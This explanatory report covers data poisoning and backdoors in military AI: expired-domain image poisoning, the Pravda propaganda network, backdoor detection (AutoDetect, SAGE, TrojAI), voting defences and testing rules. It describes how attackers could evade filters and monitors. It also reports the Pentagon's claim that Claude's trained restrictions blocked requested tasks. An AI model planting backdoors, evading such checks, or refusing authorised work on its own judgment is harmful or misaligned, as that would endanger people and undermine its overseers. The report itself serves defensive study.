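Commercial secrecy makes all these routes harder to monitor. The Brennan Center questions whether the Pentagon has access to the data it needs to check its contractors' proprietary systems. If a public dataset turned out to be poisoned, an army without such access might not know which of its weapons were affected.

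### Expired web addresses

Many of the largest image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can exploit this by buying domain names that website owners have let expire, which happens often, and putting different pictures at the old addresses. The captions in the list stay the same, so the attacker can choose a domain whose captions suit the attack.

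At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for a year. LAION-400M lists 408 million images, so 0.01% is about 41,000 images. To test a smaller attack, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy and trained a model on it. The model then gave a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time.

The researchers also checked whether anyone still downloaded these lists. They bought several expired domains from each of ten datasets and answered every request with an error message. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that somebody could have bought for less than $1,000 in total. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, and some domains had expired in that time.

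Wikipedia has a related weakness. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but many language datasets come from copies of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia makes on a published schedule. A false edit that is online when Wikipedia makes a copy stays in that copy permanently.

Practice has only partly improved since then. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted checksums. But three large datasets released after the warning had none. LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion links, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and a cleaned version followed in August 2024. Since this material went unnoticed for so long, a few thousand subtly altered pictures probably would have too. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that LAION-5B's intended successor, CommonPool, is also a list of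 links.

Some newer collections store their pictures instead of linking to them. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes one that does so partly because other people can change what a link leads to. But storage is expensive, and copyright often forbids it. Incidents1M, another image collection, still consists of links, many of them dead. *Theia* (2026) attributes the use of links to copyright and limited bandwidth.

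Checksums also reject harmless changes. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that users would have to drop an image whenever a website re-saved it in a new format. Such changes are common. Carlini and colleagues found that 183 million of LAION-400M's images had changed at least slightly within about nine months of its release, so strict checking would have discarded some 45% of the collection.

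The danger to an army comes mostly from ready-made models. Anyone who downloaded the pictures before a domain changed owners got the originals, but someone buying a model usually can't find out when its developers downloaded them.

### The Pravda network

The most discussed attempt to influence language models through public data is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread Russian propaganda. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that it has 150 domains and about 3.6 million articles. Few people seem likely to read that many articles, which led to the suspicion that they are really meant for AI.

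In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked leading chatbots about false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of their answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in the rest.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports an April 2025 test that found much less disinformation. Four chatbots gave 416 answers to 13 questions, each asked several times from Britain and Switzerland. Only 5% supported the disinformation and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some caution. The study criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for choosing obscure ones designed to get around the chatbots' safeguards.

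The choice of questions seems to explain much of the disagreement. In the April test, nearly all the Pravda citations came in answers to narrow questions on topics that serious media had not covered, such as particular claims about biological laboratories. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) asked five models 6,000 questions and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the question came from the propaganda, and the share was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. But in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. On contested questions of this kind, two models repeated claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers.

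An opponent therefore doesn't have to outweigh good reporting if it picks subjects that nobody else writes about. Most people rarely ask about such subjects, but intelligence analysts often do, for example when they want to know about a small town behind the front.

In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers from AI assistants to questions about Latvia's 2026 election. In 34.6% of the Russian answers, the assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states, compared with 9.8% of the English answers and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. These sources turned up most often on well-documented topics, so thin coverage doesn't fully explain why the assistants cited them. Only 1% of the hostile citations were to the Pravda network. Most were to overt Russian state media and institutions, which need no secret campaign to appear in search results.

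None of this is good evidence that anyone has poisoned training data. A chatbot that searches the web can cite a page whether or not the page was in its training data. To find out whether the network's articles affected the training itself, researchers would have to turn off search and compare models trained with and without them. The finding that 250 documents were enough for a backdoor isn't good evidence either, because a false claim about Ukraine, unlike a secret trigger, is contradicted by true reports.

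### What the record contains

The clearest civilian case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with the public in 2016. Users quickly made its behaviour worse. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* describes a later attempt at poisoning, in which artists on the portfolio site ArtStation responded to the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion by uploading pictures with the words "NoAI" to taint future training data. It is unclear whether this changed any generator's output.

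Hershkovitz's memorandum presents four prominent cases: the chatbot Tay, attacks on Wikipedia and LAION in 2023, the Pravda propaganda network, and the poisoning of a model that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The Wikipedia and LAION case is apparently the work of Carlini and colleagues, who showed that the attacks were possible but poisoned neither. The warfarin case was a research study. That leaves Tay and the Pravda network, and the network's effect on training is unproven. The memorandum's conclusion that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" therefore goes further than its examples support.

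Nobody has publicly confirmed that an opponent poisoned the training data of a fielded military system. In 2024 Jennifer Swanson, then in charge of software and data for the US Army's acquisition office, said at a conference, "I don't think our data is poisoned now". She went on to ask how anyone would know, so her reassurance is weak evidence. Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief* also quotes her saying that any commercial language model that learns from the internet "is poisoned today", though she seems to have used the word loosely there, for misinformation in general.

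The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no attack has happened. An army that found a backdoor in a weapon would have good reason to keep quiet, and so would whoever put it there. A backdoor may also be meant for use only in a war. If one has already been triggered, the result may have looked like an ordinary error, such as those models make in snow.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that some army has fielded a poisoned model and, if one has, a 5% chance that the public would have heard about it by now. The lack of public reports then lowers the estimate only slightly, from 20% to about 19%. It can't raise the estimate, so it isn't evidence of many well-hidden attacks either. Opponents also have easier options, such as inflatable tanks, which cost little and let their owner see whether the enemy shoots at them.

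Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains that had both a new owner and new pictures. They found one, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. This is evidence against one method of attack on those two datasets up to 2022. It is stronger evidence than a lack of reported attacks, because the search should have found such an attack if there had been one.

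### Poisoning as a weapon

Conti argues that the United States should secretly poison the data behind its opponents' reconnaissance, targeting and command systems, starting in peacetime before the models reach the battlefield. Poisoning takes few resources, while the defender has to check everything. Even where it fails technically, commanders who distrust their targeting software may return to slower human methods.

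He writes that poisoning would make misidentification more likely but would not ensure it. That agrees with the experiments, in which success varied greatly from one target to the next. An attacker would also have trouble finding out whether the poisoning had worked, because that requires access to the opponent's finished model. A general could therefore hardly plan an attack around the enemy's mistakes, even if they would be welcome.

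The legal argument rests on Title 50 of the US Code, which allows covert action if the president approves it and Congress is notified. An operation authorised this way in Washington could still violate the other state's rights. Conti accepts that the law of armed conflict doesn't bind such operations in peacetime, but he recommends following its principles anyway. He says planners should target only systems with a military purpose, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the advantage, and expect a concrete benefit.

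A poisoned targeting model may still be connected to a weapon. TNO's poisoned detectors also misidentified many vehicles in pictures without the patch, and a weapon with that fault might hit a bus. To address this risk, Conti proposes triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. Some published backdoors are that selective in tests, but an attacker who can't examine the finished model won't know whether their own backdoor is. Conti also concedes that if a corrupted system killed civilians, its owner might blame the United States. The accusation would be hard to disprove even if the model was just bad and had not been poisoned.

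Poisoned public data is even harder to contain. Hershkovitz notes that human analysts and AI systems now rely on many of the same sources, such as Wikipedia and scientific literature, so both may reason from the same false information. When they do, a human check offers less protection than it seems to. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) warn in *The Data Is the Target* that AI analysis of large amounts of data makes data corruption a possible military strategy, which could profoundly affect civilian use of data.

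ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), on strikes against Amazon's data centres, argues that commercial cloud infrastructure may become easier to justify legally as a target as it supports more military AI. The same reasoning could apply to a public map that an army uses to choose targets and an aid agency uses to find villages. The aid agency would notice a bombed data centre but might trust a corrupted map for years.

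Other countries can poison data too, and Conti admits that the United States is particularly vulnerable because it relies on open, commercial and foreign datasets. It therefore has a strong interest in keeping public data off limits. Restraint wouldn't stop an opponent who had already decided to attack, but that is a better reason to defend data than to poison an opponent's. The case for covert poisoning is weak for public data. It is strongest for a closed dataset used only for an enemy's weapons, but even there it depends on a precision that nobody has demonstrated outside a laboratory.

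### A supplier's influence over its own model

In 2026 US courts considered whether a company's ability to shape its own model can be a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude. The relevant law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt its function. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left it unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Anthropic argued that the exclusion was arbitrary,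 went beyond the statute and violated its constitutional rights. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology industry association, objects that the ruling widens what counts as a risk and leaves contractors uncertain. In August a federal judge in San Francisco had found a separate designation, made on a different legal basis, unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Although a restriction that a supplier announces is very different from a backdoor, which depends on secrecy, a buyer can't read either in the model's parameters and has to trust the supplier's account of what is there.

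## How can tampering be prevented or found?

An army that trains its own models can at least protect the training data. The simplest step is to make sure that any change to the data after the army receives them is noticed. Much of the guidance that the NSA and its partners issued in May 2025 concerns this step. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommended the guidance to arms manufacturers and owners of national security systems, among others, in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

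### Signatures and records

Under the guidance, whoever assembles a dataset should sign it digitally. The signer's software computes a checksum of the files and combines it with the signer's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed the files and that they haven't changed since.

Each person who later revises the data signs the revision. A ledger whose existing entries can't be changed keeps the whole history, so even a cropped image is added as a new entry. Developers check the database's certificate before every training run, and if the check fails, they stop and audit the database. Access controls limit who can make changes.

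These measures work well against an intruder, but much less well against a dishonest annotator who labels 250 tanks as trucks and signs the work. Every later check will succeed, because the signature proves only that these are the labels the annotator entered.

When somebody finds a false label, the army can use the record to look up everything signed by the annotator who signed it, remove that data, and identify every model that was trained on it. Without a record, the army would have to suspect the whole dataset.

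A signature on data from outside can show only that the data has not changed since it was signed. The NSA guidance therefore suggests that buyers ask for a formal certificate that a dataset or ready-made model is free of known compromised data. The word "known" weakens the certificate a lot, because a supplier who has never checked for poisoned data can honestly sign it. For pictures from the web, the guidance suggests trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. This makes an attack harder, but it also excludes rare images that were posted only once, such as a soldier's photograph of an uncommon missile launcher.

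Two other pieces of advice in the guidance look weak against backdoors. One is to add clean data until the model "forgets" the poisoned examples, but extra clean data made little difference in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The other is to treat an abrupt change in performance as a sign of attack and a gradual change as ordinary drift, but a backdoor may cause no visible change until its trigger appears.

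### Searching for patches

Developers can also screen the data before training. Liezenga and colleagues' attack on military detectors mostly failed, but they had more success in finding the altered images. Their method, AutoDetect, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds ordinary scenes fairly well but does badly with a garish artificial patch.

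AutoDetect measures the reconstruction error at each pixel and averages it over every square of 25 by 25 pixels. It then compares the highest average in the image with the errors on images known to be clean, and flags the image if that average is unusually high.

The researchers measured success by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen poisoned image a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. AutoDetect achieved 0.941 on the military vehicles, and 0.965 and 0.970 on two collections of everyday photographs. Three methods for finding defects in factory products did no better than guessing on the everyday photographs, probably because those photographs vary much more than pictures of a production line.

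AutoDetect is also practical. The autoencoder learned only from public photographs, and the comparison needed just 99 clean military images, few enough for a person to check by hand.

Its main weakness is small patches. On one collection of everyday photographs, the score fell from 0.965 to 0.527 when the patch shrank from 25 pixels across to 15. Using smaller squares raised the score for 15-pixel patches to 0.831, but 10-pixel patches remained hard to find at any setting. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that patches so small could poison a detector. They may be right, but a patch of 3 by 3 pixels was enough for the backdoors in Atari-playing agents, although the attacker there also controlled the rewards. Patches with less contrast were also harder to find.

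The test was easy in other ways too, since the researchers again used only digital patches and half of the images were poisoned. They didn't retrain a detector on the cleaned data, so it is unclear whether removing the flagged images would have stopped an attack. They don't expect the method to work on poison without a patch, which would include false labels alone and the faint pixel changes of clean-label poisoning.

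### Comparing with verified examples

People are poor at spotting clean-label poisoning. In *SAGE* (2026), Han, Atefi and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of images poisoned this way. Their own method, partly funded by the US Army and Navy, starts from a few images that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned.

A network first learns from a separate collection of photographs to place similar images close together. The method then gives each unverified image x a score between 0 and 1:

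score(x) = Σ exp(τ s(x, j)) gⱼ / Σ exp(τ s(x, j))

Both sums run over the verified images j. The similarity between x and j is s(x, j), gⱼ is 1 if j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much extra weight the closest matches get. The method discards every image that scores 0.5 or more.

Suppose there are two poisoned and 20 clean verified images, and τ is 10. An image with a similarity of 0.9 to the poisoned ones and 0.6 to the clean ones scores 0.67, so the method discards it. If its similarity to the clean ones were 0.7, it would score 0.42 and the method would keep it. A modest difference in similarity can thus outweigh the much larger number of clean images.

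Han and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images among 50,000 and only 22 verified images, two of them poisoned. In attacks on a single chosen picture, the method found at least 480 of the 500 on average and discarded fewer than 1,000 images in total. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time, compared with up to 100% without a defence. A rival method achieved the same 5% in one of these tests but discarded about 20,000 images.

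The method did less well in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes instead of ten, it found 126 of 250 poisoned images, and the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%. After cleaning, four kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10 still worked 13% to 46% of the time, down from about 90% or more.

SAGE also needs two confirmed poisoned images to start. If 1% of the images in a collection are poisoned and inspectors miss 86% of those, they must examine about 1,400 images on average to find two. SAGE therefore seems better suited to cleaning up after a known attack than to discovering an unknown one.

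The method also depends on which clean examples are chosen. When Han and colleagues picked them without making sure that every class was present, it wrongly discarded roughly 1,500 to 2,200 images instead of around 200. An army would therefore need verified pictures of even its rarest classes. The network had also learned from everyday photographs, and the researchers warn that performance may decline on other kinds of image, which for an army would include radar images.

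### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms if poisoned images are rare. Suppose a filter catches 95% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The table compares its results on a large collection that contains 250 poisoned images with its results on a collection that is 20% poisoned and the same size as MilCivVeh, TNO's military dataset.

| | 100,000 images, 250 poisoned | 1,456 images, 291 poisoned |
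|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images flagged | 238 | 276 |
| Clean images flagged | 4,988 | 58 |
| Share of flagged images that are poisoned | 5% | 83% |

In the large collection, only about one alarm in 22 is real. The total number of alarms is also little help in detecting tampering. A completely clean collection of this size would produce about 5,000 alarms, compared with 5,226 here, and few developers know their filter's error rate precisely enough to notice the difference.

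They could discard everything the filter flags. That would remove about 5% of the data and leave only 12 or 13 poisoned images, probably too few for many backdoors. In the experiments on language models, even 100 poisoned documents were not enough. But the clean images that a filter flags tend to be unusual ones, such as a truck with zebra stripes or a launcher under unfamiliar netting, so discarding them would make the data less representative.

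Alternatively, people can inspect the flagged images. At five seconds each, 5,226 images take about seven hours, which is a short time to spend on a weapon's training data. Inspectors can catch visible patches and obviously false labels, but they miss most clean-label poison.

Running a second, equally good filter over the flagged images would leave 226 poisoned and 249 clean ones if the two filters made unrelated mistakes. Their mistakes would probably be related, though, because both filters are likely to flag the same unusual images.

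### Outvoting the poison

Developers can also limit the effect of poisoned data without finding it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and takes a vote among their predictions. An image that an attacker adds or removes affects only one part, so it can change only one vote.

Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15 that a vehicle is a tank and not a truck. In the worst case, each added or removed image moves one vote from "tank" to "truck". After nine such changes, "tank" still wins by 26 to 24. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes, the runner-up has n₂ and a tie would go to the runner-up, the number of changes that cannot alter the result is

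(n₁ − n₂ − 1) / 2, rounded down

An altered image counts as two changes because its pixels determine which part it joins, so the original leaves one part and the new version may join another. The vote of 35 to 15 is therefore safe against four altered images rather than nine. If the attacker can change only the labels, developers can make the result safe against nine false labels by dividing the images without using the labels.

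No filter offers a mathematical guarantee like this one, which holds whatever the poison looks like and however clever the attacker is. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, assuming the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data. But it guarantees only that poisoning won't change the answer, so if the models would have called the tank a truck anyway, they still will.

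The guarantees are small compared with known attacks. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could protect half of the test images against nine additions or removals, while the attacks that Han and colleagues used on the same dataset involved 500 altered images. Levine and Feizi could protect half of the test images against 20 such changes on a set of German traffic signs, and against more than 500 on simple handwritten digits.

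Using more models can strengthen the guarantee, but each model then learns from less data and is less accurate. If developers divided MilCivVeh among 50 models, each would get about 29 images. Accuracy would fall most for rare objects. If a collection has five pictures of a certain missile launcher, at most five of the 50 models will be trained on one, and the others will normally outvote them. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), which deals with data about linked items, reports an extreme case. When an attacker could corrupt both the labels and the links, the data were so sparse that they could typically be divided into only about ten parts, which left hardly any protection against even one corrupted label or link.

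*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee without more data by using each example in several models in a controlled way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting of this kind is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if the individual models learn as much as possible from little data. If so, an army would gain more from models that learn well from a few examples than from a better voting scheme.

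The original guarantee is also pessimistic, because it assumes that one false label is enough to change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many false labels each model can withstand. If changing each model's vote in the example took at least three false labels, an attacker would need at least 30 to force a tie. On CIFAR-10, ten models with this calculation could withstand up to 26.5% more false labels, for the median test image, than 1,000 models without it. Far fewer models can therefore be used, but the exact calculation applies only to false labels and to an idealised, infinitely wide neural network.

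Voting may also do better in practice than the guarantee suggests. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes an attack that manipulated 10% of the examples used to teach a language model which answers people prefer. The attack worked 9% to 47% of the time on a single model, depending on the subject and settings, and at most 3% of the time on a voting group of 20 models.

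All of this requires that the models share nothing else that an attacker could have poisoned. If an army downloads one ready-made model and fine-tunes 50 copies on separate data, a backdoor in the original can give the attacker all 50 votes. The NSA guidance also recommends combining several distinct models, because poison may affect only some of them.

### Looking for backdoors in finished models

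An army that buys a finished model often can't screen the training data. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, therefore started the TrojAI programme to find backdoors in models after training. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing, but treats anyone who wears a military patch as a civilian.

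The programme ran as a series of competitions from 2020. The organisers trained large numbers of models, planted backdoors in some, and asked research teams to write software that could identify the models with backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, when the inspector has similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to detect.

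Trigger inversion is an attempt to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the software picks a class, such as "truck", and searches for a small change that makes the model label many different images "truck". A clean model normally requires a large change, so if a small patch is enough, the software has probably found a trigger. Trigger inversion takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

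The table gives some results for trigger inversion. The area under the ROC curve measures how well the software separated backdoored models from clean ones.

| Task of the inspected models | Date of the round | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | February 2021 | 0.61, 0.90 and 0.93 (three teams) |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Object detection | February 2023 | 0.93 |
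| A game called LavaWorld, learned by trial and error | July 2023 | 1.00 |
| Recognising hostile network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Writing text | April 2024 | 1.00 (two teams) |

The figures for object detectors are encouraging for armed forces, but the table overstates how well trigger inversion works. It covers only the rounds in which the method worked acceptably, just over half of them. The teams also tuned their software to each round. When the organisers ran detectors from one image-classification round on models from another, many did noticeably worse.

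An attacker can also make a backdoor harder to find by making it less reliable. In the language-model round, every planted backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, and four teams' software identified the backdoored models perfectly. The organisers then tried the same software on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and in the worst case it did no better than guessing. In an earlier round with models that answer questions, weaker backdoors made little difference to detection. A weak backdoor can still be useful in war, because an enemy with 100 marked vehicles would benefit even if the trigger hid only 40.

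The software raised alarms about some models that nobody had tampered with. These models had learned a shortcut from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and the software found a small change that exploited it. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans". They are worth finding because an enemy could use one just like a planted backdoor. But the buyer can't easily tell whether the supplier was dishonest or merely careless with the data.

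The perfect score for language models is weak evidence that detection would work on the largest ones. The inspected models were small by current standards, and their triggers were fixed phrases. Today's largest models can respond to far subtler triggers, such as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, and Reese and colleagues say that traditional detection is computationally infeasible for these models.

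A backdoor still has to be removed after it is found. In one test on street-sign classifiers, cutting out suspicious parameters left the backdoors working 24% of the time and reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%. A newer method, which corrects the signals inside the network as an image passes through, reduced the backdoors' success rate to 7% and kept the accuracy of clean models at 98%. But it had been trained on 288 similar networks, half of them with backdoors, and an army would first have to build such a collection for its own detectors. The final report concludes that complete removal remains unsolved, because defenders can't be certain that nothing is left. An army that has clean data would be wiser to train a new model.

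### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these tests used attacks that were not designed to avoid the defence. Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that filters based on rules of thumb have often failed once attackers adapted to them. An attacker could try to evade AutoDetect by using a smaller patch or one with softer colours. Trigger inversion assumes a small and consistent trigger, so an attacker could use a large or variable one, or several triggers for the same class.

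SAGE relies on poisoned images resembling one another, so an attacker could try to evade it by making them more varied. Han and colleagues expect that this would make each image less effective, but they did not test any such attacks. Their figures are therefore best read as results against attackers who do not know about SAGE.

The voting guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the method, as long as the number of changes stays below the limit. Signatures also work against an attacker who understands them, unless the attacker steals a key or bribes someone who has one.

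Defenders have one advantage over attackers because they can act last. An attacker who poisoned a dataset in 2024 had to guess which filters an army would use later, and can't revise the images now. If the army has kept the images in a signed archive, it can search them again whenever a better filter appears. It can also have an expert examine a random selection of images, which the attacker couldn't have predicted. An army that bought only the finished model can do neither because it doesn't have the images.

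### Malicious simulators

Few of these measures work against a simulator that its own supplier has tampered with. A dishonest supplier will sign the malicious version. Developers could record the agent's experience and screen it, but they would rarely have confirmed examples of tampering to compare it with.

Voting fails if all the agents train in the same tampered simulator, because they will all learn the same faulty behaviour. Comparing agents trained in simulators from unconnected suppliers could reveal the tampering. If two agents stop at an intersection and a third drives on, someone should investigate. But tampering causes such a disagreement only when the trigger is present, and agents trained in simulators that have not been tampered with also behave differently from one another.

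Inspecting the finished agent is more promising because it requires no access to the simulator or the training record. TrojAI's software perfectly separated clean agents from backdoored ones in two rounds of LavaWorld, a simple game. It is unclear whether the same methods would find a backdoor like Daze's in an agent that flies a fighter.

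## How can armed forces test for these failures, and what do their rules require?

Screening data and inspecting models will miss some faults, so armed forces also have to test the finished system in the conditions where it will be used.

### Designing a test

The army first has to describe in writing where and how it will use the system. Engineers call this description the operational design domain. For a vehicle detector, it might specify a colour camera used in daylight, 100 to 500 metres above farmland or towns, with at most a dusting of snow. A commander who wants to use the detector at night can then see that nobody has tested it for that.

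The number of conditions to test grows quickly. Four seasons, three kinds of sensor and five regions make 60 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 18,000 trials. Few armies have that many pictures of enemy vehicles, so testers have to choose the combinations that are most likely, or in which a mistake would do the most harm. They should report a separate score for each and list the combinations they skipped.

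A team separate from the developers should supply the test pictures. Ideally, it collects them in regions and on dates that the training data don't cover, and uses its own annotators, who are less likely to repeat the developers' labelling mistakes.

Developers also shouldn't be able to try the same test repeatedly. Suppose a company submits 20 versions of a detector, all with a true accuracy of 80%, for a test on 400 images. By chance alone, the highest-scoring version will score about 84% on average, and the company will offer that one to the army. Testing the chosen version again on fresh images would remove this advantage.

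An agent that learned in a simulator needs a test outside that simulator, either in one from another supplier or, better, in real flights.

Average scores are a poor guide to how a system will perform against an enemy who looks for the worst case, so armies also use red teams, people who play the enemy. A red team can try paint, netting and decoys on a detector and keep whatever fools it. It can also test the developers' defences against poisoning by hiding, say, 50 altered images in a copy of the training data. If the developers find 40 of them, they would probably find between 67% and 89% of similarly altered images. They might still miss a kind of poisoning that the red team didn't think of.

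### What 300 successes prove

Suppose a detector makes no serious mistake in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

For p = 1%, this is 4.9%. A detector that fails at least 1% of the time would therefore pass at most about one such test in 20, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1%. After n trials without a failure, they can say with the same confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/n.

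| Trials, all without failure | Failure rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | below 9.5% |
| 300 | below 1% |
| 3,000 | below 0.1% |
| 30,000 | below 0.01% |

One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. Supporting a claim of fewer than one wrong target in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, far more than anyone could run in the field. Even if all of the hundred or so test points from the X-62A's missile-evasion flights had gone perfectly, they could support only a claim that the failure rate was below about 3%.

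Requiring a perfect record can also reject good systems. A detector that fails 0.5% of the time comfortably meets a 1% limit, but has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A longer test that permits a few failures is fairer but costs more.

The trials also have to be independent, and images from the same flight usually aren't, because they show the same vehicles in the same light. Suppose 300 images come from ten flights, with 30 images from each, and the correlation between results within a flight is 0.5. The images are then worth only

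300 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 19

independent trials. A clean record on all 300 supports a failure rate below about 14%, not 1%. Testers who have money for 300 images should therefore spread them over as many flights as they can.

### Why more trials don't rule out a backdoor

Suppose an army thinks there is a 10% chance that a supplier planted a backdoor in a detector. It runs 300 trials, none of which contains the trigger, and sees no failures. A well-made backdoor does not affect the detector's output on images without the trigger, so a backdoored detector was as likely to pass as a clean one. The chance of a backdoor is still 10%, and more trials without the trigger would not change it.

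In war, the enemy decides how often the trigger appears. If the detector fails on a share p of ordinary vehicles and a share s of vehicles with the trigger, and a share q of all vehicles carry it, the overall failure rate is

(1 − q)p + qs

None of the vehicles in the test carried the trigger, and the detector failed on fewer than 1% of them. If the enemy puts the trigger on 40% of its vehicles and the trigger works 95% of the time, the detector could fail on up to 39% of all the enemy's vehicles.

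Testers could add possible triggers to their images, but there are far too many to try them all. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels, each in one of 256 shades of grey, can take about 5 × 10²¹ forms. A backdoor may respond to patterns that resemble its trigger, which helps a little, but an army that suspects a backdoor would still do better to inspect the model and trace its training data than to run more trials.

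### Monitoring in use

Once a system is in use, software can compare each new input with the training data and raise an alarm when the input differs too much. The system then needs a safe fallback, such as asking a person or breaking off the attack.

False alarms limit how sensitive such a monitor can be. If it wrongly flags 1% of familiar images, a drone that processes ten images a second will produce 360 false alarms an hour, and its operator will soon ignore them. Developers can have the monitor raise an alarm only when most images over several seconds look unfamiliar, but then it reacts more slowly.

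The right fallback depends on the machine. A reconnaissance drone can refer the decision to its operator. An attack drone with a jammed radio link can only abort the attack, and an enemy who discovers this can protect vehicles by making them look unfamiliar. A pilot who has to take over an aircraft while it is dodging a missile may not have time to respond effectively.

Armies also need to watch for slower changes across all their systems. One simple method is to have people label 100 randomly chosen images every week, including images where the detector found nothing. If accuracy has fallen from 90% to 70%, a sample of that size will nearly always show it. The labelled images are also useful as new training data.

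Monitoring can miss a backdoor even when the enemy uses it. If the poisoned network computes nearly the same features for a tank with the trigger as for an ordinary truck, a monitor that relies on those features will not flag the tank as unusual.

### The Pentagon's directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets the main American rules for testing autonomous weapons. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It requires realistic tests of both kinds, which must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapons will work against an enemy who adapts.

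Several of the directive's provisions apply to training data, though it never mentions them explicitly. Relevant staff must be able to audit a weapon's data sources. The definition of failure includes the effects of decoys, unanticipated situations and enemy infiltration of the industrial supply chain, the last of which presumably covers a poisoned dataset. Testers must confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data, as they would have to if an enemy changed its camouflage.

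After any such change, testers must check that critical safety features still work, and they should use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. Automation saves time, but a simulator is a poor check on an agent that learned in it.

The directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient. It gives no failure rate, number of trials or list of conditions, and leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to later research. One programme could therefore accept 300 trials without a failure while another demanded 3,000. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. In December 2024, the Pentagon's operational test office issued one manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems and another on validating the simulators that testers use.

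Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Before giving the second approval, the officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data inputs and use. A substantial change in the intended surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures requires a new review, so moving a weapon from the desert to the Arctic might well require one.

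Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this senior review, though they still need testing. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Lawmakers have drafted a provision that would require Congress to be told of any waiver within 30 days, according to a summary by AGORA, an archive of AI policy.

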